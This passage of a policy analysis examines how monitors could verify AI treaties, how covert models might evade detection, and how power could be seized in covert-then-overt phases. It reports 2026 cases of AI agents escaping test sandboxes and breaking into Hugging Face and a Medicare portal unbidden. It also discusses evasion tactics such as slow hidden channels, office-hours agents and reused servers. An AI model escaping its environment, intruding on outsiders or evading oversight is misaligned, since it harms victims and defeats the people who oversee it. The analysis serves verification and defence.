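4. Later, the monitors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce traffic that matches them.

The operator has therefore committed to its records in advance. It can't rewrite them once it learns which ones the monitors want, because the new version wouldn't match the hash.

Storing the traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips writing 200 million tokens a second would produce about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives to store it would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The real cost should be much lower, because the calculation adds about 200 bytes of formatting to every token and assumes no compression.

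Recording traffic is better at stopping large leaks than small ones. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to block all hidden communication is probably futile. They argue that very slow channels can't carry most useful output, but they still see a risk that somebody will do undeclared work inside the cluster and send out only a brief result. That risk seems greater for using a model than for training one, because a trained model takes up perhaps a terabyte, while the result of a month's work on a design problem may fit on a page. They therefore recommend separate checks on how chip time is used. Their calculations also concern traffic to outside customers, and a government's research agents might send out much less.

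### Re-running a random sample

A matching hash shows only that the operator kept the traffic. Somebody has to run the job again to find out which model produced the traffic. Under the scheme in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the operator sends the selected inputs and outputs and the declared model to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre. Each side supplies some of these computers, and they all repeat the job and compare results. If the operator declared an approved model but used a covert one, the results won't match. If they do match, the monitors learn only that the sample passed.

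They don't have to check much. If a share p of the records is illicit and monitors check n of them at random, then

chance of drawing at least one illicit record = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of records are illicit and monitors check 5,000 at random, the chance that they check at least one illicit record is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or about 99%. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. In the overview's hypothetical example, 200,000 chips answer 17 billion requests a day, so 5,000 checks would cover one request in 3.4 million.

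| Illicit share of records | 1,000 checks | 5,000 checks | 50,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 63% | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

Small uses are harder to catch. The earlier software project, with 50 agents working for eleven days, needs 5–90 chips, or 0.0025–0.045% of this fleet. If it accounts for the same share of the records, 5,000 checks a day have a 12–89% chance of drawing at least one of its records each day, and at least a 75% chance over all eleven days. Repeating the checks helps more than repeating satellite images does, because each day's sample is a new random draw.

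The formula holds only if all the work left a record, so monitors also need to account for chip time. It also gives only the chance of drawing an illicit record, which examiners may not recognise. If they recognise half of the illicit records they see, the chance of detection falls from 99% to 92%. If they recognise one in ten, it falls to 39%.

The test can also produce as many false alarms as real ones. If 0.1% of records are illicit, a sample of 5,000 contains about five of them on average, and a test that wrongly flags one lawful record in a thousand adds about five false alarms. The overview warns that an agreement would soon collapse if monitors treated every technical fault as cheating. But if the operator can plausibly blame every anomaly on a fault, the checks deter less. The overview recommends testing the system in advance to learn what its false alarms look like, and agreeing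 on a procedure for investigating mismatches, but it doesn't specify the procedure.

### What engineers had built by 2026

Nobody has built the whole system. The overview is a working draft that asks readers to point out its mistakes.

Re-running jobs is the method that has advanced furthest. It was unclear whether it would work, because the same model can give slightly different results on the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips do many additions in parallel, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip is handling at once.

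*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that these differences are mostly predictable. Repeated runs gave identical results when the chip model, weights, software, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the operator would need to log just one extra number per step.

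Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. He tested it on a model with 4 billion weights, mostly one section at a time. The program matched the results of four types of Nvidia chip in every bit, including all 71 million numbers he compared in one part of the model. Monitors could therefore re-run a job without owning the same chips. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors running continuously would be enough, however large the monitored data centre is.

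The program doesn't yet handle chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most frontier models. Cankaya expects that it can be extended to both, and several mixture-of-experts models gave identical results when he ran them repeatedly on the same equipment. He didn't test training, but monitors looking for a finished model mainly need to check inference.

Exact matching also leaves less room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that if monitors accept approximate matches, the unexplained variation in the output of 200,000 chips could carry 40 megabits a second in the worst case. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in under three days.

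The traffic recorder exists only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second. A typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Monitors could also wipe the chips' memory from time to time and let the operator reload only approved models. This would directly target a covert model, but an initial test by the engineering company Amodo Design took about 24 hours for one rack and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. According to the overview, wiping working memory should take only tens of minutes, and built-in drives should account for most of the delay.

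Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the isolated computers unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it. In one demonstration, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 5,000 proofs a day would require about 46 chips. The overview extrapolates that a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many chips.

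*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates human inspection of data centres as deployable now, but inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. It cites a separate judgement that the strictest level of auditing, which would add surprise visits, destructive tests of sample chips and continuous monitoring, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

A small group produced the evidence for the technical tools. Naci Cankaya of MIRI wrote the overview and the paper on exact re-running, and led the work on recording traffic. Independent experts haven't yet tried to break a complete system, so nobody knows how well one would withstand a determined state.

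### An approved model doing forbidden work

If a model is forbidden, monitors who can identify it don't need to know what it was used for. Purpose matters when an agreement bans certain uses or allows a model only for civilian work. The same approved model can help a hospital read scans and a weapons office analyse test data. The overview describes the secret use of approved models for banned purposes as the hardest violation to detect.

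Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the underlying difficulty in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They classify technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need a closer look to detect cheating when the uses look alike, but a closer look also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is deeply integrated. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to be hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

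Missile silos are easy to control by this standard, because they have no civilian use and satellites can count them without revealing much else. AI inference is among the hardest things to control, because military and civilian versions can share the same chips, software and weights, and the records of what people ask a model may contain medical files, trade secrets and war plans.

The isolated computers are meant to avoid this trade-off by telling inspectors almost nothing except whether somebody broke a rule. That could work for identifying a model, since the weights either match an entry on the list or don't. To judge purpose, software would have to interpret the requests. A calculation of how a blunt object heats up as it re-enters the atmosphere could be for a space capsule or a warhead, and the software may need to know who asked and what they asked the day before to tell which.

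Random sampling makes this problem worse. The overview favours small records because monitors can check more of them for the same effort, and it suggests that small records needn't be less informative. That is reasonable for identifying a model, but one record from a long project may reveal little about the project's purpose. Monitors could ask for the surrounding records too, but they would then see more secrets.

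Tools for judging purpose are at an early stage. The overview describes a prototype by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model examines readings such as power and memory use, but the prototype only distinguishes training from inference and estimates a model's size. Anthropic's Clio, which summarises what customers use its models for, comes closer to judging purpose. It has caught coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't let it trigger penalties automatically. Neither was used on a government trying to disguise its work. Monitors can re-examine stored records when better software becomes available, so a state that disguises its work today can't be sure the disguise will still work in three years. By then, though, the response window may have closed.

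A treaty could try regulating the models themselves instead of judging the purpose they are used for. Baker and colleagues mention a rule that would restrict frontier models specialised for military use, perhaps by limiting the weapons data that goes into them. They add that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks, and such models would be too small for their methods to check.

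### Exempting military and intelligence computing

Governments would probably want to exempt military and intelligence computers from monitoring, but these are also where a government is most likely to run a covert model. Monitors cannot find a model in an exempt data centre by sampling, no matter how many records they check elsewhere.

Even a small exemption can leave many chips outside the scheme. Epoch AI's central estimate is that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. If a country with that many chips exempted 1% of them, it would have 20,000 H100 equivalents outside the scheme, twice as many as in the example's training cluster. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) similarly argues that checks that sort permitted from forbidden chip use give high confidence only if they cover virtually all of the relevant clusters, because inference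 needs relatively few chips.

States could agree on a fixed number of exempt chips, and inspectors could count them without seeing what they are used for. This would limit the scale of covert use but not prevent it. With a cap of 1,000 H100e, an exempt site could generate about 500,000 tokens a second under the earlier example's favourable assumptions. That equals 1,800 to 18,000 people working around the clock on tasks the model can do, by Epoch AI's conversion. The cap would have to fall over time because more efficient models could do more work on the same chips.

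If no data centres were exempt, a rival's equipment would have to go inside an intelligence agency's data centre. The re-running computers would handle the agency's own requests and answers, and the overview warns that even a few leaked bits could matter there. The hashes don't reveal content, but their number rises with traffic, so a rival might notice that an agency had become unusually busy before an operation.

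Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They had to check a warhead without learning its design, so researchers built devices that measure its radiation and display only a pass or a fail. According to the overview, three decades of work on electronics that both sides could trust produced only very simple chips. The overview therefore proposes that each side use its own computers and compare the results, but no intelligence agency has yet accepted this for its most secret work. If none does, monitors could at best verify that a covert model isn't running on a country's civilian computers.

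### Disclosure rules for internal use

Some laws already require AI companies to report on models they run internally. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send confidential summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

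The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to report on each of their most capable models. The report covers how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. But the report is due when the company puts the model on the market, so a company may never report on a model it uses only internally.

Regulators can learn from such reports that an honest company is running a powerful unreleased model, and roughly what risks the company sees. The reports don't list every task or show how all chip time was used, and they go to the company's own regulators, not to a rival state. At about 2 × 10^25 operations, the run in the opening example would be above the EU's 10^25 threshold for presuming systemic risk, but well below California's threshold.

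Both regimes largely exclude government programmes. SB 53 leaves lawful activity of the federal government out of its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a government asked a private company to run a covert model, the rules might still help a little. SB 53 forbids companies from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report them, so hiding the model could require more people to lie, and some of them might refuse. But employees could hardly count on that protection if their own government were behind the violation.

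## Which routes to strategic advantage leave traces

The owner of a covert model gains an advantage over rivals only when someone acts on the text, code or other data the model produces. Monitors may notice those actions even if they never find the chips. How noticeable the actions are depends on whether the owner uses the model for AI research, intelligence, persuasion, cyber operations, weapons or industry.

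### Faster AI research

The owner can use the model to develop its successor. Agents write code, run small training experiments and read each other's results, all on one cluster. The site needs nothing from outside except power and supplies, so the only likely witnesses are the staff and anyone already watching the building.

A better model gives a state power over another only when its owner uses it. But by the time rivals see the results of that use, they may come from a model several generations ahead of the one whose training the rivals missed.

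Anthropic's figures suggest that such internal use can grow quickly. Mint reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its Claude models "lead" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's R&D Automation Index. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked entirely without people. The company compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can do little to check the figures.

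In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's claims about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample. Later in the year, METR got far better access, including internal data and interviews with employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

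Outsiders could see little of this. The AI systems behind the acceleration included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October and not released. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. In August, Anthropic had said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

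METR's own findings are also hard to check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback but argued that the details could show others how to go faster. More broadly, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

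Anthropic invited METR in, but a state with a covert model would keep outsiders away. The state would probably speed up its research less than Anthropic did, because Anthropic had about 120 times as many chips as the 10,000 in the earlier example, and research requires chips for experiments as well as for agents. But if an agreement has frozen everyone else's models, even slow progress extends the state's lead.

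### Intelligence analysis and planning

A state can also use its model to find what human analysts missed in the intercepted messages, satellite images and sonar recordings it already collects. The model can compare war plans or advise negotiators too. The only output is a briefing for a few officials. Rivals see only the decisions that follow, which could equally come from good judgement or luck.

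The advantage becomes real the first time somebody acts on a briefing, perhaps within days of the model's first use. It could also be very large. If a model learned to locate a rival's missile submarines from existing sonar data, the rival could no longer count on those submarines surviving a first strike, and satellites would show no change at all. (Whether any model could do this is unknown.)

Acting on secret knowledge can reveal it. The Allies faced this problem for most of the Second World War, after codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England learned to read many German and Italian ciphers. The Allies called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

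### How the Allies hid what they knew

Some uses of Ultra left almost nothing for the enemy to see. From June 1941 the British read German naval messages with little delay and steered convoys around the waiting submarines. A submarine captain who saw no ships couldn't tell that a convoy had been diverted. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) reports that sinkings fell from 282,000 tons a month in the four months to the end of June to an average of 120,000 tons a month in the rest of the year. It cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships.

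*Enigma*, an unsigned online history, describes how the Allies usually hid their use of Ultra when attacking enemy convoys in the Mediterranean. When Ultra gave a convoy's position, they first sent an aircraft or a submarine for the crews to notice, and attacked only afterwards. The crews' reports then gave a false explanation for the loss. If the Allies couldn't arrange a cover story in time, they couldn't use the intelligence, according to Teaching History with 100 Objects' *enigma cipher machine*, a page for British schools.

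Secrecy also made the intelligence less persuasive. Commanders normally received a summary instead of the decrypted message. In May 1941 Churchill had the full text of one message sent to the British commander in the Middle East because it was "more impressive than paraphrase" (International Churchill Society, 2013). Some commanders didn't take the early Ultra intelligence seriously, and the unsourced summaries probably contributed to this.

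In the most famous story about this restraint, which is probably false, the British learned of the German plan to bomb Coventry in November 1940 and left the city undefended to protect their source. Hinsley says there is no substance to claims that Ultra was of any value during the German bombing campaign of that period.

A rival can reduce an advantage without knowing where it comes from. In the Second World War, the Allies used cover stories to hide that they were reading Axis messages, but the Axis could still see its losses. In late 1941, attacks guided by decrypts raised those losses on the supply route to North Africa from 20% to 50% of the ships that sailed. Germany responded by sending more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean. These forces suppressed the British base on Malta, and the shipping decrypts lost their value for a time.

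The public learned about Ultra only in 1974, when a former British officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*. The historian Harold Deutsch was astonished by how little anyone had speculated about Allied codebreaking before then. For almost thirty years, historians had given other explanations for battles that Ultra influenced.

### How much rationing costs

A state that wants to keep its model secret would have to ration its use in the same way. Suppose a secret source offers N chances to act, and each use has a chance q of exposing it. If exposure ends the advantage, then

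expected uses = (1 − (1 − q)^N) ÷ q

An owner who acts on all 150 chances, with a 5% risk of exposure each time, can expect about 20 uses before exposure. If the owner instead acts only on the 100 chances for which it can arrange cover, and cover cuts the risk to 1%, it can expect about 63 uses. That is about three times as many, but 58% fewer than the 150 it would get from a source nobody could discover. The loss in value may be less than 58% if the owner can choose to give up the least useful chances.

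Ultra was worth a great deal to the Allies even though they rationed its use. Hinsley argues that without it they might have had to postpone the invasion of Normandy from 1944 to 1946, though he admits that such reasoning is speculative. Ultra's value suggests that a state could gain a lot from using a secret model sparingly when a few decisions matter far more than the rest. The case for catching a model in use assumed that such a state would gain little.

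Ultra's value depended on the military forces available to act on it. In May 1941 the British had full details of the German plan to attack Crete but still lost the island. At El Alamein, according to Hinsley, an advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft mattered more than Ultra.

The use of a covert model might be easier to notice than Ultra was. Ships sink for many reasons in a war, so a well-aimed attack didn't stand out, but a run of unexplained successes in peacetime might. Rivals who already suspect cheating would also be more likely to believe the right explanation. However, Germany could have ended the Allied advantage by changing its ciphers, whereas a covert model would still work after being exposed, so its owner would have to fear retaliation more than losing the tool.

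### Persuasion and cyber operations

To influence people in another country, the owner has to get messages to them. A mass campaign needs websites, social media accounts or paid go-betweens, and the platforms, journalists and security services of the target country may find them. These would be evidence of a campaign, but people could have run it without a forbidden model. The owner gains an advantage only if a parliament votes differently or an ally changes sides, and even the owner may not know whether its messages were the cause. A less visible method is to have the model advise diplomats on what to offer, since no machine-written messages are then sent out.

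Part of a cyber operation is also invisible, because the model can search for flaws in a copy of the rival's software on the owner's own computers. The break-in sends traffic into somebody else's network, where the victim, its security contractors or the companies carrying the traffic can notice it, as they did in several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026. If the aim is theft, the owner gains an advantage as soon as it has copied the data, so detection a week later only limits further losses. If the aim is sabotage, the owner may leave malicious code in a power grid for years before triggering it, and the defender can remove the advantage by finding the code in that time.

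### Weapons design

A model can design a weapon, but the state still has to obtain materials, build and test prototypes, manufacture the weapon and train people to use it. Foreign intelligence agencies have a chance to detect each step through suppliers, satellites or spies. American agencies, for example, detected Russia's testing of the 9M729 missile.

Faster design shortens only part of weapons development. If a weapon normally takes ten years, three of them for design, a model that finished the design overnight would still leave seven years of work. The model could save more time by reducing the number of failed prototypes, though that would also leave fewer tests for others to watch.

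Software is a significant exception. The model might write a better guidance program for the state's existing missiles, or find a way for its existing drones to work together. The state can install the new code in a hangar within weeks. Rivals would count the same missiles and drones as before, and might learn of the change only from a military exercise or a war. Biological weapons need more than software, but a dangerous programme could fit in an ordinary-looking laboratory.

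### Why industrial growth would be hard to hide

A model that could run factories and design robots would give a state the largest advantage, because it could multiply the state's total output of goods and weapons. It would also be the hardest to use in secret. For this reason, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's Plan A argues that covert projects are less frightening than they seem.

The commenter imagines a world in which states have dismantled the supply chain for advanced chips, but a covert project still builds a model smarter than anyone else's. To turn the model into power, its owner would have to build robots, use them to build better robots, and use those to make more chips and armies of drones. Because hardly anyone else would have advanced computers or robots, other states would very likely notice the factories. Having already blown up their own chip-making machines, they would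 be willing to bomb them. The commenter also puts the chance that spies would uncover the project at over 70%, and expects most of its chips to fail after about five years with no easy way to replace them.

For the same reasons, the commenter doubts that the United States or China would try, particularly since governments willing to sign such a treaty would be afraid of AI themselves. Someone objects in reply that fear would only make these governments agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain from breaking it.

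The commenter's one exception is a superintelligence that could build an invincible army of microscopic robots in a basement, without factories. The argument is also weaker if the agreement permits a large legal robot industry, as Plan A would. A covert model's owner could then take over existing data centres, factories and drones, and skip most of the construction.

Rivals' chances of stopping an industrial expansion depend on how long it takes. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. The method uses input–output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. According to Forethought's interview with Binder, *how fast is post agi growth*, this pace would hold even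 under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

If its output doubled every year, a secret robot industry that started with 0.1% of a rival's output would need about ten years to catch up. Starting from 1% it would need almost seven years, and from 10% a little over three. A smaller start is easier to hide, but it gives rivals longer to notice the growth. These estimates assume AI and robots that can do every job, so catching up would take longer with a less capable model.

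A large industrial state could move faster by automating the factories it already has. If it started level with its rival, it could have twice the rival's output after a year. Nobody could miss the new mines and power stations, but a year isn't long for governments to agree on a response. For example, the United States first raised the 9M729 missile with Moscow six years before it left the treaty that banned it.

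The commenter's exception therefore seems too narrow. A great power doesn't need microscopic robots to skip the industrial stage, because it already has armed forces that better intelligence and software could strengthen. The argument applies best to a state that is much weaker than its rivals and would have to build the means to challenge them.

### Preparing in secret and acting in the open

The visibility of factories is less reassuring if they are built only after a long period of secret preparation. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an AI that seeks power for itself in two phases. In the covert preparation phase, it develops a robust plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers don't shut it down. In the overt implementation phase, it may be so capable that it no longer needs to hide. A government in control of its model could follow the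 same order, doing its research, intelligence work and planning in secret and starting to build only once it believed that nobody could stop it.

On this view, rivals would still see the factories, but too late. In *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI similarly expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to avoid alarming anyone until it is confident that a first strike would succeed, and rejects the assumption that governments would have time to respond.

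How many traces a route leaves depends largely on how far the model can prepare without outside tests, since each test gives others something to notice. A government would be reckless to stake its survival on a cyber weapon or battle plan that had never been tried against a real opponent. A model two or three years ahead of its rivals would probably need many trials. A superintelligence might need very few, though nobody knows how many.

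The table compares the routes for a state that already has modern armed forces and uses a model a few years ahead. The ratings are rough judgements, and the delays run from the start of the work until the advantage becomes real.

| Route | Possible advantage | Visibility to rivals | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Large, but only through another route | Very low | Months to years |
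| Intelligence and planning | Moderate to very large | Low, if the owner rations its use | Days to months |
| Persuasion | Uncertain | Low for private advice, moderate for mass campaigns | Months to years |
| Cyber theft | Moderate to large | Moderate | Days to weeks |
| Cyber sabotage | Large, but often brief | Low until triggered, then high | Weeks to years |
| Software for existing weapons | Moderate to large | Low until used | Weeks to months |
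| New weapons | Large | High during testing and deployment | Several years |
| Industrial and robotic expansion | Very large | Very high | One year to more than ten |

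## How long it took to discover unauthorised AI intrusions in 2026

The dates of several accidental break-ins in 2026 give some idea of how quickly victims notice an intrusion by AI and how long it takes to trace one. AI agents that American companies were training, testing or running broke into other organisations' computers while working on their assigned tasks, without being told to. No state was hiding a treaty violation, and the companies eventually explained what had happened.

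### Two break-ins and their dates

One victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. Some of the agents got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face's internal systems for material that would help them pass. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

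The other was Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Event (days since the first break-in) | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
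|---|---|---|
| First break-in | 11 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed without help | By 16 July (5 at most) | Did not notice |
| OpenAI knew of its agents' role | 20 July (9) | By 12 August (54 at most) |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9) | 10 September (83) |
| Public learned whose agents they were | 21 July (10) | 24 September (97) |

Sources differ slightly on some of these dates. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), runs from 9 to 13 July because it includes the agents' preparations on somebody else's server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare break-in to 18 June. Both dates are right because the break-in happened between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in California.

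In similar accidents, Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company disclosed the breaches on 30 July, three to four months after the earliest one.

The shortest delay came after OpenAI began watching its models in real time during tests. The company alerted the New South Wales government to another break-in within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

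### Noticing a break-in

Hugging Face found the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out real threats from many harmless alerts. There was a lot of activity to detect. The company's analysts recovered about 17,600 actions taken over four and a half days, or roughly 160 an hour.

Hugging Face may have been slow to react. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists an improvement that lets a serious alert reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The agents copied a private dataset of test material about a day and a half after they first got in. A state seeking that dataset would have had it before the company announced the intrusion.

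The Medicare break-in took about an hour, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, didn't notice it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The victims differed as well as the size of the intrusions, so these cases don't establish that victims notice large intrusions and miss small ones. Hugging Face is a technology company with a modern security team. The Medicare portal was an old system that held statistics and no patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so the agency had less reason to watch it closely. A state that wanted military secrets would face better defences, but it would also try harder to avoid them.

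OpenAI had far more information than either victim but still missed what was happening. On 27 June, its security software raised an alert about agents in the same kind of test. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After a second alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Staff had seen the activity, but the managers responsible for security incidents didn't understand that the agents were coordinating.

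### Recognising that an AI did it

By 16 July, Hugging Face was confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. It cited many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and signs that the attacker had built on an existing tool for AI security research.

Hugging Face reached this conclusion without OpenAI's records, using its own logs and others it recovered from the outside server the agents had used as a base. Its analysts first tried to study the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The analysts then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

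A covert owner could make this step harder by running fewer agents, slowing them down and limiting them to office hours. The owner would lose some of the speed that makes the model useful, but might accept that for a single valuable theft.

Recognising that an AI was involved also doesn't show that the model was forbidden. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. It didn't publicly raise the possibility of a company's unreleased research model, which turned out to be the main model involved.

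### Identifying the model and its owner

OpenAI and Hugging Face briefly investigated the same intrusion without knowing it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual activity on the company's own network, but the activity at first seemed unrelated to the attack.

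While investigating that alert, OpenAI's staff examined an account on an outside storage service where agents had been leaving files. They found Hugging Face access keys there and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of the keys because the attacker had stolen them. During its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

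Hugging Face already had two clues to the owner. It might eventually have recognised the server's name, or the police might have obtained the storage account's records. But OpenAI's agents weren't working for a spy agency. A careful state planning an untraceable operation would keep its own server names out of the attack and rent the storage through somebody else.

Hugging Face couldn't have identified the model even if it had known the owner's name. OpenAI's internal records showed that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, took part. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the research model's main steps against Hugging Face. An outsider would have struggled to distinguish the two models by the skill of the attack alone, although some of the similarity may have come from agents sharing methods.

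That distinction would decide whether a violation had occurred under a treaty that forbids one model and permits the other. Outside experts got a closer look in this case, but only because OpenAI let them in. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. A treaty violator wouldn't give outsiders that access, and it could deny everything if a rival raised the matter through an incident channel like the one between the United States and China.

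A wrong guess about whose AI it was could also be dangerous. Schneier thinks that if a Chinese company's model had broken into Hugging Face, the result would have been an international crisis. For at least four days, the public knew that an AI had attacked an important American company but not whose it was. During that time, governments that already suspected each other of cheating might have accused one another of the attack.

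### An espionage campaign that used a commercial model

At least one earlier campaign was deliberate. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group.

Anthropic discovered the campaign by monitoring its own service, not because a target complained. It noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts and warned the organisations. It knew from the start that an AI was involved and which model it was, because the requests arrived on its own servers, but it still had to work out who was behind the accounts.

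The owner of a covert model would run it on its own chips, so only the owner would have the kind of records that exposed the espionage campaign. Its rivals would have to rely on what the targets noticed, and the targets noticed nothing in the Medicare case.

### Few break-ins or many

Rivals can expose the owner of a covert model only if they notice a break-in, recognise it as the work of an AI, and trace it to that model. If they notice half of the owner's break-ins, recognise half of those, and trace a tenth of the ones they recognise, the chance of exposure per break-in is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2.5%. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of exposure is 22% after ten and 92% after a hundred. If rivals can trace only one in a hundred of the attacks they recognise, the chance reaches 22% only after a hundred break-ins.

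Those percentages are invented, but the 2026 cases suggest that the last step is the hardest for outsiders. The cases also show why the break-ins may not be independent. OpenAI's agents used one outside storage account for several days, and staff who examined it found evidence of attacks on more than one organisation. If an owner reuses servers or methods, one mistake could expose many past operations. Using separate servers and methods for each operation would reduce that risk, but this is harder to manage for a thousand operations than for ten.

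Even a model's owner can miss light use of it. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. Six days later, they found another version still running with little traffic. They had every record they needed and a strong reason to look, so rivals without those records or that reason would probably have missed it for longer.

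Responding to an intrusion can take up much of the time left after its discovery. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and take the portal offline, and the prime minister's office heard about the break-in only on 19 September, nine days after the email. This was a minor incident in which the culprit had confessed and described what it did. A government that had to establish a rival's guilt without a confession would need longer.

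Accidents could, however, expose an owner who never intended to attack anyone. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment even though OpenAI wanted them to stay in it. A covert model could do the same during testing and lead investigators to a site that satellites had missed. The owner could largely prevent this by disconnecting the site from the internet, but then couldn't use the model there for cyber operations or give it live access to outside information. Real-time monitoring, which OpenAI has used since the summer, would also help the owner stop its agents before a rival noticed them.

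### Break-ins that only the owner can count

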